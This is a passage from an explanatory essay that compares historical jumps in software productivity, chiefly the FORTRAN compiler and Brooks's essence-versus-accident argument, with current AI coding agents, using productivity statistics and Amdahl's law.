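# Historical Precedents for Sudden Rises in Software Productivity and What They Imply for AI-Driven Programming

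## What counts as a sudden rise in software productivity

Software productivity is the amount of useful software that people produce per hour of work. Engineers have tried to raise it since the 1950s, when programmers wrote instructions in code specific to one machine. Several new tools since then have come with forecasts that programming would soon be cheap and easy, and artificial intelligence has revived those forecasts. AI tools that suggest code came into wide use in the early 2020s. Coding agents, which carry out whole tasks with little supervision, from editing files to running tests and submitting the result, followed in 2025 and 2026. Some forecasters expect these systems to multiply the supply of software within a few years. Others expect the increase to take decades, because writing code is only one part of making software.

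People expected a sudden jump before AI programming agents existed. Katja Grace (2015), of the research group AI Impacts, listed their reasons. A single insight can transform what a program does, and nobody has to build a factory before using a new algorithm. The ingredients of intelligence might also turn out to be simple, and software that helps write software might speed up its own development.

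We can test these reasons against history only if "sudden" has a fixed meaning. The best-known threshold comes from Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 operating system. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), he asked whether any single development would raise productivity tenfold within a decade, which requires growth of about 26% a year.

Total software output can grow without a rise in productivity. If programmers become faster, both rise, but if more people start to write programs, output rises and productivity can fall. Suppose a tool attracts nine amateurs for every professional, each working the same hours at a third of the professional's speed. Output quadruples, hours rise tenfold, and output per hour falls by 60%. More programmers may not even increase output, since Brooks's law holds that adding staff to a late project makes it later. Faster machines can also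 increase output. They shorten the wait for a result, let programmers write simpler and less efficient code, and make practical some programs that were once too slow to be worth writing. Brooks did not expect faster machines to help everyday programming much, and judged that thinking would still be the main activity of a programmer's day even with a workstation ten times as fast.

### Measures of software output

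Nobody has found a satisfactory unit for "useful software", so researchers count something nearby.

Lines of code are a popular measure mainly because they are easy to count. As *A Neuro-Fuzzy Method to Improving Backfiring Conversion Ratios* (2015) points out, the count keeps changing while programmers add and remove code, so it works best once development is over. Premraj, Kitchenham and colleagues, in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Productivity Over Time*, add that the count depends on layout and programming language, and that most software engineering does not directly involve code. Language is the worst of these problems for comparisons across decades. If a programmer moves to a language that needs a quarter of the lines and finishes the same program in half the time, productivity has doubled but lines per hour have halved.

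AI distorts the count the other way. Wes McKinney, the creator of the data-analysis library pandas, wrote in a 2026 essay that agents write larger and more convoluted programs than people do. In two of McKinney's own projects, at around 100,000 lines, agents had begun to struggle with code that earlier agents had generated.

Function points avoid the language problem. Allan Albrecht of IBM introduced them in the 1970s to measure what a program does for its users. The analyst counts such things as inputs, outputs and stored files, and weights them by complexity. Premraj and colleagues call function points the least bad alternative. But vague requirements produce inconsistent counts, and, as *A Neuro-Fuzzy Method to Improving Backfiring Conversion Ratios* warns, a system of 1,000 points is not simply twice as large as one of 500. The counting rules also change over time. The Finnish database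 that Premraj and colleagues used went through three versions of the method between 1978 and 1995, and its owners had to recount every old project. Function points don't measure quality either, so a team can produce them faster by neglecting reliability.

Studies of recent AI tools mostly rely on records from shared code stores. A commit is a saved change to a program, a pull request is a request to add changes to the shared version, and a release is a version published for users. Researchers can easily count millions of each. But the same change might be one commit or ten, depending on the programmer, and a pull request may never be accepted. McKinney describes open-source projects overwhelmed by 3,000-line pull requests, some from people who had not fully read the code they were submitting. Releases are a closer measure of what reaches users, though many released programs find none.

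Repairs inflate these counts too, because the fix for a faulty change is another commit, another pull request and often another release. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, therefore measures throughput separately from instability, which is the share of deployments that need immediate repair or exist only because something broke. The blog essay *Let's talk about LLMs*, from April 2026, reports DORA's finding that AI adoption raises both throughput and instability. It also objects that DORA measures productivity by asking developers. In a trial by the evaluator METR, developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

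Use by customers seems to be the most important measure, and it gives the most surprising result. The official index of output per worker at US software publishers rose from 3.8 in 1987 to 39.3 in 1997 (2017 = 100), according to *Output per Worker for Information* from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. This tenfold rise in ten years began the year after Brooks's essay. Output per hour also rose tenfold, based on compounding the yearly changes in FRED's *Labor Productivity for Information*.

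So by one official measure a sudden rise has already happened, but what grew was mostly the number of copies sold. The statisticians derive output from sales, adjusted for price changes, so a publisher that sells a word processor to ten million people instead of one million has ten times the output with nearly the same number of programmers. Brooks had already observed that n users of one system multiply its developers' productivity by n. The gain to the economy was real, but it is poor evidence that anyone wrote software faster.

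Growth then slowed sharply. Output per worker rose about 3.7% a year from 1997 to 2024, but only about 1% a year over the last ten of those years. The first estimate for 2025 is much higher, with output per hour up 12.9% according to FRED. One year is weak evidence, especially since two nearly identical series show different growth for 2023, 0.5% in one and 6.9% in the other.

Averages over long periods hide the slowdown in productivity growth. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2014) put the industry's productivity growth at 12.5% a year from 1987 to 2012, but that average is high mainly because of the first decade. Another Bureau of Labor Statistics summary reports annual growth since 1987 of 9.4% in productivity and 16.2% in output. Additional hours of work account for the difference, roughly 6% a year.

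Official price indices measure productivity indirectly, because software of a given quality should get cheaper if programmers' output per hour rises faster than their pay. In FRED's *Private fixed investment, chained price index*, the price of US business software falls from 217 in 1959 to 100 in 2017, a little more than halving. Wages rose several times over in that period, which implies that productivity much more than doubled, but over nearly six decades. The price of software that firms write for themselves barely moved in some periods, such as 1985 to 1991, when it went from 109.5 to 111.5 in FRED's *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*. By 2023 it had fallen only to 89.8, according to the October 2024 version of that index.

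These indices are nearly useless for spotting a jump because of how statisticians build them. In-house software has no market price, so the US Bureau of Economic Analysis works from costs. Fleming (2024) explains in *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software Pricing and Developer Productivity Measurement* that the Bureau multiplies the number of programmers and systems analysts by their wages, assumes that half their time goes into new or improved software, and applies a productivity adjustment to the resulting price. An index based on wages can fall only as fast as that adjustment allows. For packaged software, the Bureau starts from observed prices and subtracts a fixed 3.192% a year to correct a known bias, so the correction does not reflect any change in pace.

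Other methods give very different answers. Fleming estimated that effective software prices for firms' technology departments fell 6.4% a year from 2015 to 2021, compared with 2.0% in the published figures. *Seasonality and Prepackaged Software Price Indexes*, which uses shop-scanner data, found that packaged software of constant quality got 16.8% cheaper each year from 1997 to 2003. At that rate, a price falls by two-thirds in six years, compared with about 11% at 2.0% a year.

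### Long-run growth in software projects

Records of individual projects come closer to answering Brooks's question because they compare the size of a finished program with the hours spent on it, and they suggest that productivity has grown slowly.

Premraj and colleagues analysed about 600 projects that Finnish companies completed between 1978 and 2003. Mean productivity was 0.177 function points per hour in a sample from 1978 to 1994 and 0.233 in the projects from 1997 onwards, a gain of about a third. The midpoints of the two periods are 10 to 14 years apart, depending on how one allows for the scarcity of early projects, so productivity grew by roughly 2 to 3% a year.

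The comparison is rough because the early sample holds only new programs while the later one includes maintenance, and because projects for insurers, among the least productive in the database, became more common over time. When the researchers controlled for industry and project type, productivity improved until the early 1990s, worsened until about 1997 and then improved gradually. Productivity varied far more between projects than over time. Even after the researchers discarded implausible cases, the best project produced 27 times as many function points per hour as the worst.

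A database kept by the measurement company QSM has an even flatter trend. TechWell's *Long-Term Trends* (2015) reports that hours per project had fallen by nearly two-thirds since the early 1980s, while project size had fallen by three-quarters. Taken at face value, those figures mean that size per hour fell by about a quarter. QSM's own productivity index, which also accounts for delivery time, peaked between 1995 and 2000 and then slipped slightly. QSM suspects that the peak was partly artificial, because repairs for the year-2000 date problem involved little original design. Small projects also score lower than large ones in its data, so the decline in project size pulls the average down.

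Neither database is a random sample, and both may miss real gains in quality or features. But the measured growth is far below Brooks's threshold. At 3% a year, a tenfold rise takes 78 years, and at 2% it takes 116.

### Brooks's argument and Amdahl's law

Brooks thought that slow growth followed from the nature of the work, which he divided, in terms he took from Aristotle, into essence and accident. The essential work is forming the concept of the program: deciding exactly what data it holds, how its parts relate and what it must do in every case, then testing that design. The accidental work comes from the tools. It includes expressing the design in a programming language, fitting it into a machine's memory and speed, and waiting for the results. ("Accidental" here means incidental, and has nothing to do with mistakes.)

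Brooks argues that four properties make the essential part of building software hard. Software is complex for its size because programmers merge similar parts, leaving no two alike. It must conform to arbitrary rules and interfaces that other people designed. It keeps changing because users find new purposes for successful programs, and because those programs outlive the machines they first ran on. It also has no natural shape in space, so engineers cannot draw it as architects draw a building.

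In this view, past gains came from removing accidental difficulties, and each gain ended once its difficulty was gone. High-level languages spared programmers the details of bits and registers, and Brooks reports that most observers credited them with raising productivity at least fivefold. Time-sharing, which let many people use one computer interactively, removed the long wait for results. Cutting response time below about a tenth of a second brings no further benefit, because people don't notice shorter delays.

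Brooks's forecast that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade follows from simple arithmetic. If accidental work is a fraction a of the total, eliminating it makes the whole job 1 / (1 − a) times faster. A tenfold gain therefore requires a to be at least nine-tenths, and Brooks doubted that it was anywhere near that. The forecast is narrower than its reputation because it covers only *single* developments. Brooks expected that disciplined work on many innovations together would eventually yield a tenfold improvement.

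The same reasoning appears in computer engineering as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 applied it to machines with many processors. If a part of a job takes a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding is 30% of a project's work and a tool makes it ten times faster (s = 10), coding shrinks to 3% of the original time while the other 70% takes as long as before. The project then takes 73% of the original time, an overall speedup of S = 1 / 0.73, or about 1.37. If coding took no time, S would be about 1.43. Brooks's nine-tenths rule is the special case in which s is infinite.

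| Share of the work that speeds up | Whole job, if that share becomes 10 times faster | Whole job, if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| One-sixth | 1.18 times faster | 1.2 times faster |
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The table includes one-sixth because of a scheduling rule in Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), which assigns one-sixth of the time on a software task to coding. *Let's talk about LLMs* applies this rule to AI. If the rule holds, even instantaneous coding would save only a sixth of the time.

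The formula is exact, but its inputs are guesses. In 1986 Brooks wrote that he believed conceptual work takes most of the time, but he did not base this on a time study. The formula also assumes the amount of work stays fixed. Faster coding can create more work elsewhere, such as more code to review, which makes the real gain smaller than S. (Economists use a similar idea in weak-link models, where the slowest of several steps that cannot replace one another limits output.) Faster coding can also shorten neighbouring steps, which makes the real gain larger than S.

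### Reuse and automation

People can avoid essential work altogether by using existing software. Brooks accepted much of this objection and called the growth of a mass market the most profound long-run trend in software engineering. A $100,000 package cost about as much as one programmer for a year, and the buyer got it immediately.

Brooks argued that firms had started to buy packages more because relative costs had changed than because packages had improved. Someone who paid $2 million for a computer in 1960 could afford another $250,000 for a custom payroll program. The buyer of a $50,000 office machine in the 1980s could not, and changed the firm's payroll procedures to fit the package. In a preface to an online copy of Brooks's essay, the software engineer Brad Cox says he founded a company and wrote a book because he disagreed with its main conclusion. The book is about a market in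 which software components are property.

Reuse can easily meet a tenfold threshold if productivity is measured by software in use, as it did in the publishers' figures between 1987 and 1997. It helps much less when no package fits the problem, and the hours in project databases come from people in that situation.

The more radical objection is that machines can do the essential work themselves. Brooks considered "automatic programming", the generation of a program from a statement of the problem. He granted that it worked in a few narrow fields such as sorting, where problems have few parameters, many known methods of solution and explicit rules for choosing among them, but he found it hard to imagine how the technique could spread to ordinary software. *Essence and accident in language model-assisted coding*, on sicpers.info, observes that it has since spread, and that people now describe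 a program to a language model in plain words and get working code.

The main dispute is how much of Brooks's argument still holds. McKinney hardly writes code by hand any more and calls the gains enormous, but still thinks Brooks was right about what remains. Agents do accidental work so easily that they create new accidental complexity, and a person must still decide what to build and what to leave out. McKinney allowed that these complaints might look quaint within two years.

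sicpers.info sees a gain on the essential side. The model builds the wrong thing, the user realises what the instructions had left out, and the next version is closer, all in less time than it once took to build a prototype and show it to the customer two weeks later. That counts for more than it may seem to. Brooks himself recommended rapid prototyping as an attack on the essence, on the grounds that clients cannot specify a program completely before they have tried some versions of it.

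*Let's talk about LLMs* makes the strongest claim, that anyone who accepts Brooks's argument must conclude that language models cannot deliver a tenfold gain. This conclusion also requires assuming that the models only speed up the writing of code. Brooks calls work essential when it is inherent in the problem, which does not mean that only people can do it. If an agent also drafts the specification, designs the program and tests it, those tasks count toward p in Amdahl's formula as well, and the maximum speedup rises. A tenfold rise then requires the remaining human time, including review and repair, to fall to a tenth of the time that the same software used to take.

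### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) examined how often technologies improve this abruptly, measuring each advance in years of earlier progress. It extrapolates the past trend of a historical record, such as the tallest building or the fastest Atlantic crossing, and calculates how many years early the next point arrived. In its example, a quantity that has grown by two units a year rises from 600 to 800 in five years. That increase would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

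The group examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found that 20 of them had at least one jump worth ten or more years of earlier progress. Ten events clearly delivered over a century of progress at once, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons. The nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of earlier progress in explosive energy per unit of weight. These rates are roughly upper limits, because the researchers looked for cases that seemed likely to contain jumps.

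Only two of the 38 trends in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) concern software, and neither jumped more than ten years ahead of its earlier trend. One is the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, which the paper describes as so smooth that a point four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out. The other is the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, for which the paper had only two years of earlier results to compare. Both trends measure how well a program performs, and none of the 38 measures how much software a programmer produces. The nearest equivalent is cotton ginned per person per day, on which Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 was 10 to 25 years ahead of a noisy and unreliable trend.

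The method allows a rough conversion of Brooks's threshold, a tenfold gain over ten years, into years ahead of schedule. If productivity had been growing by 2 to 3% a year, that gain would put software projects about 70 to 105 years ahead, close to the group's line for a large discontinuity. The same gain would not put them ahead of schedule if productivity had been growing as fast as it did at US software publishers between 1987 and 1997.

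Grace also found that jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in other kinds of trend (4.6 per trend compared with 0.7). Code written per hour is such a feature, while useful software per hour is closer to a measure of overall value, so a jump in code written need not bring an equal jump in useful software.

Some jumps came from gradual progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes became steadily faster for 16 years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far without stopping. When one could, in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Steady gains in the reliability of coding agents might likewise save little human time until people can stop checking every change.

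## The first compilers, 1954 to the 1960s

Compilers crossed a threshold of this kind in 1957. Earlier systems had made programming easier, but they slowed the computer so much that hand-written code was often cheaper overall. That April, IBM released FORTRAN, a programming language for its 704 computer, with a compiler whose output ran about as fast as an expert's code. About 18 months later, FORTRAN was producing more than half of the machine instructions at the 60 or so sites that had a 704. FORTRAN is probably the most cited example of a real jump in software productivity.

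### Programming costs before FORTRAN

Until 1954 almost all programmers wrote in machine language or in assembly language, which gives each machine instruction a short name. Many computers had no instructions for floating-point arithmetic (calculation with numbers of very different sizes), so programmers had to supply routines for it. They also had to fit everything into a very small memory.

Backus, who led IBM's FORTRAN project, described the costs that motivated it in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981). A computer centre usually spent at least as much on programmers as on the computer, and debugging took up a quarter to a half of the computer's time. If the centre spent equal amounts on each, programmers accounted for 50% of its costs and debugging for another 12.5 to 25%, or up to three-quarters in total. Backus expected that share to grow as computers became cheaper.

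"Automatic programming" already offered some relief. The term covered almost any program that did part of a programmer's clerical work. The most popular systems simulated a computer that was easier to program, and they slowed the real one by a factor of five or ten. Most of the running time went into floating-point routines, which were so slow that nobody noticed other inefficiencies. The 704 did floating-point arithmetic in its circuits about ten times faster, so any inefficient instructions that a compiler added around the arithmetic would now noticeably slow the program.

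Backus believed that FORTRAN's acceptance would be in serious danger if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones. As a rough calculation, suppose programming and debugging account for 75% of a computing centre's costs, running finished programs accounts for the other 25%, and a compiler cuts programming and debugging costs to a quarter. If the finished programs run at full speed, the centre's total cost falls to 44% of what it was. At half speed it falls only to 69%, and at a tenth of full speed it rises to 269%.

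Half-speed code would therefore still have saved money at an average centre. But a site that ran the same large program every day spent most of its budget on running it, so half-speed code would have lost it money. According to Backus's 1978 talk, printed as *Transcript of Presentation*, the 704's main customers were aerospace firms with big problems to solve, and his group thought these firms would not widely use a system that produced inefficient code.

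The FORTRAN group forecast that a compiled program would run in about the same time as a laboriously hand-coded one (IBM, 1954). In the same report, the group expected FORTRAN to "virtually eliminate coding and debugging" and so, in a sentence quoted on Hacker News, to cut the cost of solving a problem by more than half. Backus later admitted that the speed forecast rested more on faith than on knowledge. Most customers who heard the plans in 1954 and 1955 didn't believe them because they had heard too many glowing descriptions of clumsy systems.

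### How the compiler worked

A FORTRAN statement resembles algebra. For example, `X = A * B + C` multiplies A by B, adds C and stores the result as X. The same calculation takes four instructions in assembly language on the 704.

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `LDQ A` | Load A into a register, a fast storage cell used for arithmetic |
| `FMP B` | Multiply it by B |
| `FAD C` | Add C |
| `STO X` | Store the result in memory as X |

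The compiler wrote these instructions itself, and it also looked for savings. Backus, Beeber and colleagues, in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, their 1957 paper on the finished system, gave the example of a single statement that solves a quadratic equation:

`ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A`

Here `SQRTF` means square root and `**2` means squared. The expression `B/2.0` appears twice, but the compiled program calculates it only once. The program also squares the number with one multiplication instead of calling the slower general routine for powers.

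Loops and tables of numbers were harder to translate well. A FORTRAN programmer writes `A(I,J)` for the number in row I and column J of a table, and uses a `DO` statement to repeat steps while I or J counts upwards. The computer stores the table as one long list, column after column. If each column has 20 numbers, the position of `A(I,J)` in the list depends on I plus 20 times J, so a simple translation would multiply every time the program looked up a number in the table. Good programmers avoided this by moving 20 places along the list to reach the next number in a row. The compiler had to analyse the whole program to find out where this shortcut would work.

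It did the translation in six stages:

1. Read the program once, translate the formulas, and file everything else in tables for later.
2. Translate the loops and table lookups, using the shortcut wherever a `DO` statement controlled the counting.
3. Merge the results into one program for an imaginary 704 with an unlimited number of index registers, the registers that hold positions in a table.
4. Simulate the program's flow, choosing between branches with random numbers, to estimate how often each part would run.
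5. Convert the program to use the three index registers that the 704 really had, keeping the extra loading and storing out of the busiest parts.
6. Assemble the final binary program and add any library routines it needed.

Most of this machinery existed to make the compiled code fast. The group's members often suspected an error when they read that code, then studied it and found it correct. Norm Hardy, who worked at the Livermore laboratory, recalled that about ten years passed before another compiler optimised as well. McJones's *History of FORTRAN and FORTRAN II* collects this and other users' memories.

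The compiler took 18 person-years to build and contained about 25,000 instructions, or five or six instructions per person per working day. Backus had told customers that it would be ready in about six months. The group finished it more than two years later, and until then kept estimating that it needed another six months.

### What early users gained

Backus and colleagues estimated that preparing a problem accounted for about two-thirds of the cost of solving it on a large computer. They had expected FORTRAN to cut coding and debugging to less than a fifth of the previous work, and wrote that their own experience confirmed this. Their main example was a single job, in which a programmer took a one-day course and then wrote a 47-statement program in four hours. The compiler turned it into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The first run gave wrong results, and the programmer found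 and corrected the faulty statement. The programmer estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging.

That is a sixfold saving if a day means eight hours, excluding the course and the debugging. The group chose the example themselves and warned that one such case seldom measures a system's usefulness well. They estimated that, across their first set of programs, coding in assembly language took 4 to 20 times as long as in FORTRAN, with the largest gains on programs full of loops and tables.

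Backus (1957) reported in *Present Status of FORTRAN*, a memo to an IBM colleague, that customers estimated programming with FORTRAN took between a tenth and a half of the time and money it had taken before. These estimates were impressions, and IBM, which collected them, wanted the system to succeed.

The Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract, had better evidence. It recorded programming time and the machine time used in debugging for many assembly language jobs and many FORTRAN jobs. Backus reported the result as a cost per debugged machine instruction in his November 1958 paper *Automatic Programming*. Counting instructions can be misleading when the language changes, but this comparison was fairly sound because compiled and hand-written programs for the same job were about the same length. However, the two groups contained different jobs, which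 may explain some of the difference in cost.

George Ryckman's *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks* gives a customer's account of early compilers, describing studies made at General Motors Research Laboratories while he supervised computer operations there. Excluding the time spent formulating and analysing a problem, programming and coding with a compiler took a fifth to a tenth of the effort that assembly language required. The overall saving on a typical programming assignment was much smaller once the laboratory added the cost of computer time for compiling, recompiling and debugging.

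| Source of the figure | What it compares | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Backus and colleagues, their own estimates | Coding time | 4 to 20 times |
| Customers' estimates, from Backus | Time and money for programming | 2 to 10 times |
| Service Bureau Corporation records, from Backus | Cost per debugged instruction | About 4 times |
| General Motors studies, from Ryckman | Programming and coding effort | 5 to 10 times |
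| General Motors studies, from Ryckman | People and computer costs of a programming assignment | 2.5 times |

The two General Motors figures are consistent if programmers' effort had been between two-thirds and three-quarters of the cost and the other costs did not change. That agrees well with what Backus said about computer centres in general.

The 1957 paper's figures also imply a modest overall gain. If preparation is two-thirds of the total cost and falls to a fifth of what it was, the new total is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/5), or about 0.47 of the old one. Total cost therefore falls by a factor of about 2.1, and even free preparation would reduce it only by a factor of three. This is Amdahl's law applied to money, and the result matches the 1954 forecast of "less than half the cost".

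Customers may have noticed the shorter wait more than the lower cost. Backus and colleagues wrote that planning, writing and debugging took more than 90% of the elapsed time for a problem. If those steps had taken a fifth as long, results would have arrived about 3.6 times sooner.

FORTRAN therefore fell short of Brooks's tenfold threshold. The largest ratios cover coding alone. At General Motors, the saving in effort reached tenfold only at the top of the range, and adding back the hours spent on formulating problems would push it lower. Still, the gain was far from gradual. At the 2 to 3% a year seen in later project databases, a gain of 2.5 to 4 times would take roughly 30 to 70 years, and many sites got it in a year or two. (No comparable trend exists for the early 1950s, so this is only an indication of scale.)

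### Adoption and resistance

FORTRAN spread quickly. Eight months after it arrived at General Motors, it accounted for 40% of the load on the laboratory's 704. In September 1957 Backus predicted that within six months it would handle more than half of the scientific problems on 704s everywhere. A survey of 26 sites in April 1958 nearly confirmed this. Over half used FORTRAN for more than half of their problems, and almost all used it for some. By the autumn there were 66 machines at some 60 sites. The claim that FORTRAN produced more than half of their instructions came from usage reports, and nobody seems to have audited it.

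FORTRAN's audience was small, and IBM could send the same magnetic tape to every site. Switching to FORTRAN also paid for itself almost immediately. According to the *Transcript of Question and Answer Section*, Backus said in 1978 that a hostile audience had accepted it so quickly mainly because of economics.

Backus wrote in *Programming in America in the 1950s* that many programmers saw themselves as a priesthood guarding mysteries too complex for ordinary people. Some professionals had even opposed letting users enter decimal numbers. The priesthood welcomed tools that removed clerical drudgery but met any plan to open programming to outsiders with hostility and scorn. J.A.N. Lee, who introduced Backus's 1978 talk, admitted that he had been one of those who steadfastly resisted.

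Backus's best example of the priesthood's resistance is a compiler that J. Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It could translate algebraic formulas by 1953, four years before FORTRAN's release, and hardly anyone took notice. But its programs ran about ten times slower than hand-written code. It also worked only on Whirlwind, a one-of-a-kind machine, so programmers elsewhere could not have adopted it even if they had wanted to. They also had good reason to doubt that a compiler could produce fast code, since every system they had tried was slow. Once a fast compiler existed, the resistance seems to have delayed FORTRAN's adoption very little.

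Some limits remained after adoption. Compiling was slow, at about 100 instructions a minute, and optimising small programs that ran only once was largely a waste of time. *FORTRAN* (Backus and Heising, 1964) describes a case in which compiling took 20 minutes, ten of them spent on a step that left the program unchanged. At General Motors, programs of more than 300 to 400 statements were usually too expensive to compile and test, because any correction meant compiling the whole program again. FORTRAN II, released in spring 1958, largely removed this obstacle by letting programmers compile parts of a program separately.

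### Hopper's compilers and COBOL

Grace Hopper and her colleagues at Remington Rand, which made the UNIVAC computer, had produced programs called compilers since the early 1950s. These were simpler than modern compilers. Hopper's A-2 mostly gathered ready-made routines from a library and inserted the right memory addresses into them. *Transcript of Presentation* reproduces a sample program in which some operations take one line, others take up to four, and parts are still in machine code. Backus judged A-2 harder to use than the systems that imitated a more convenient computer. But he was a rival, and he warned in his essay on the 1950s that participants' histories tend to favour their own work.

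Hopper's larger contribution was to business computing. She argued that people who processed payrolls and inventories should be able to write programs in English words instead of mathematical symbols, and she built FLOW-MATIC in the later 1950s to let them do so. It strongly influenced COBOL, which a committee of computer makers and users designed in 1959 with the support of the US Department of Defense. A COBOL programmer could write `MULTIPLY HOURS BY RATE GIVING PAY`. The Defense Department's purchasing power then pushed manufacturers to supply COBOL compilers.

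COBOL saved work in a different way, by letting firms move a program to another manufacturer's computer without rewriting all of it, although differences between compilers still caused work. Its supporters also hoped that managers could read programs, and perhaps that fewer specialists would have to write them. English words made statements easier to read, but somebody still had to decide how a payroll program should treat overtime, sick pay and a missing time card. The FORTRAN results may not apply to business programs, which consist largely of records and rules, because they come from scientific programs full of formulas, where a single statement could replace many instructions. In 1958 Backus thought that business languages were still too rigid to describe many useful procedures, and that fast output mattered even more in business than in science.

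### More programmers and the software crisis

The new languages let more people write programs. Backus and colleagues reported successful one- to three-day courses for people with no computer experience. At General Motors, the 15 to 20 full-time programmers had become a bottleneck, so the company trained its engineers to write their own programs. Ryckman estimated that the computer workload at the company's laboratory then grew at least three times as fast as it would have with the original programmers working in assembly language. Much of the new work came from people outside the programming group, so this growth overstates the gain in productivity.

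The same thing happened nationally. Rough estimates from the period suggest that the United States had a few thousand programmers at most in the mid-1950s and around 100,000 by the late 1960s, when employers complained that they could not hire enough. That is at least a twentyfold increase, while early FORTRAN users recorded two- to fourfold savings in cost. Most of the growth in software output over those years probably came from the additional programmers, who also had many more and much larger computers to program.

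Ryckman said that the savings at General Motors soon meant less because programs became larger and more complex and could no longer be compared directly with the old ones. Some of the new programs would not have existed without a compiler. In 1958 several researchers were using FORTRAN to write programs that played chess or proved theorems in geometry. The geometry program was expected to reach about 16,000 machine instructions, and some of these researchers felt that writing it in machine code would be virtually impossible.

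In October 1968, eleven years after FORTRAN's release, NATO gathered about 50 specialists in Garmisch, West Germany, to discuss what many of them called a software crisis. Large systems were arriving late, over budget and full of errors. The most famous of these was the operating system for IBM's System/360, whose development Brooks had managed. He later estimated that it took perhaps 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966, nearly 280 times the effort that went into the first FORTRAN compiler.

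IBM's programmers wrote most of that operating system in assembly language and got little of the saving that FORTRAN brought to scientists, so the crisis does not show that compilers failed. It shows that ambitions for software outgrew a large gain in one step of the work. In a 1972 lecture, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra blamed the growth in computing power, saying that programming had been a mild problem with a few weak computers and had become a gigantic one with gigantic computers. Compilers did not reduce the work of dividing a system among hundreds of people and making their parts fit together, which grew fastest.

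### AI as the next compiler

Some people describe AI coding tools as the next compiler, arguing that programmers will stop writing in programming languages just as they once stopped writing machine instructions. In the 1950s, people already thought of compilers as a step towards AI. Backus presented the 1958 paper at a symposium on the mechanisation of thought processes, and wrote that turning a stated task into an efficient program might count as thinking. Promoters of even earlier systems had claimed that the systems had almost human abilities to understand what a user needed.

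Much of this history carries over to AI-driven programming. Experts doubted that a machine could match their work, often for good reasons, and many changed their minds once it could. Productivity rose most in one step of the work and much less over the whole job. Newcomers could write programs after a short course. The meaning of "coding" may also change again. The commenter on Hacker News who quoted the 1954 forecast argues that it came true, because "coding" then meant only the last step of writing instructions, after someone had analysed the problem and planned the program. "Coding" and "programming" came to mean the same thing only after compilers had taken over that step.

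The largest difference is that a compiler follows fixed rules. IBM's 51-page manual defined each FORTRAN statement, so a compiled program was either a correct translation or a wrong one. If a statement broke the rules, the compiler reported an error instead of guessing, as it did when the Westinghouse Bettis laboratory ran its first test in April 1957 and a particular statement was missing a comma. A request in English has no such definition. "Remove duplicate customers" doesn't specify whether two people with the same name and address are duplicates, and a language model will usually pick an answer and produce a program that runs.

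The FORTRAN compiler used random numbers in its fourth stage, but only to estimate which parts of a program would run most often. A poor estimate could make the program slower but could not change its results. When the compiler at Lockheed began to behave differently from one run to the next, an IBM engineer treated this as a malfunction and traced it to faulty hardware. A language model given the same request twice, however, can produce programs that give different results, and both may be reasonable interpretations of the request.

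Because the compiler followed fixed rules, programmers needed only to make their FORTRAN programs correct, and IBM fixed errors in the compiler separately. During 1957, IBM collected error reports from around the country and sent correction cards to every site, so one repair helped everyone. An error in AI-written code often occurs only in that code, so someone has to find it there. Programmers also kept the FORTRAN version and compiled it again after each change. Users of AI tools usually keep the generated code but not the conversation that produced it, so they or their agents must later understand and modify code that no person wrote.

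Reviewing generated code can cancel much of the gain from writing it faster. Suppose coding takes half of the hours on a project and a tool makes it ten times faster. If nobody has to read the tool's output, as with a compiler, the whole project becomes 1.82 times faster. If people must review the new code, and that takes 40% of the original coding time, the project becomes only 1.33 times faster.

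People did not trust the first compiler's output immediately. Ryckman recalled many translation errors at first, and said that it was "great sport" at General Motors to scan the compiled code and either marvel at the compiler or question its sanity. Programmers stopped reading the output as errors became rare. AI tools don't follow fixed rules, but they could earn similar trust if thorough tests or mathematical proofs reliably caught their mistakes. Somebody would still have to check that the tests or the proved statement described what users wanted, which was not necessary for trusting a FORTRAN compiler.

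AI tools can also cover far more of the work than FORTRAN did. FORTRAN took over the coding and made debugging easier, but people still chose the method and judged the results. A coding agent can do some of that too, but each task it takes over is another that people have to check.

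## Fourth-generation languages, CASE tools and spreadsheets

By the late 1970s many companies wanted more programs than their programmers could write, as General Motors had in the 1950s. Suppliers marketed two remedies as revolutionary. With a fourth-generation language (4GL), users would describe the report or screen they wanted, and the computer would work out the steps. With CASE (computer-aided software engineering) tools, an analyst would draw diagrams from which the tools would generate the program. The electronic spreadsheet, which appeared in 1979, was not designed to solve this problem, but it probably led more people to write programs than all earlier programming languages combined.

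### The backlog and the promise

Corcoran and Macmillan (1982), in *A Productivity Analysis of Nonprocedural Languages*, a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, illustrated the backlog with an imaginary manager who needs an analysis of marketing failures for tomorrow's board meeting. The company's data processing department has two years of requests waiting. Giving this one priority doesn't help much, because somebody still has to design, write and run the program and check its results. The department's analysts complain that small urgent jobs keep them from their large projects. They also repeat an estimate that demand would soon require as many programmers as California had people, then about 24 million.

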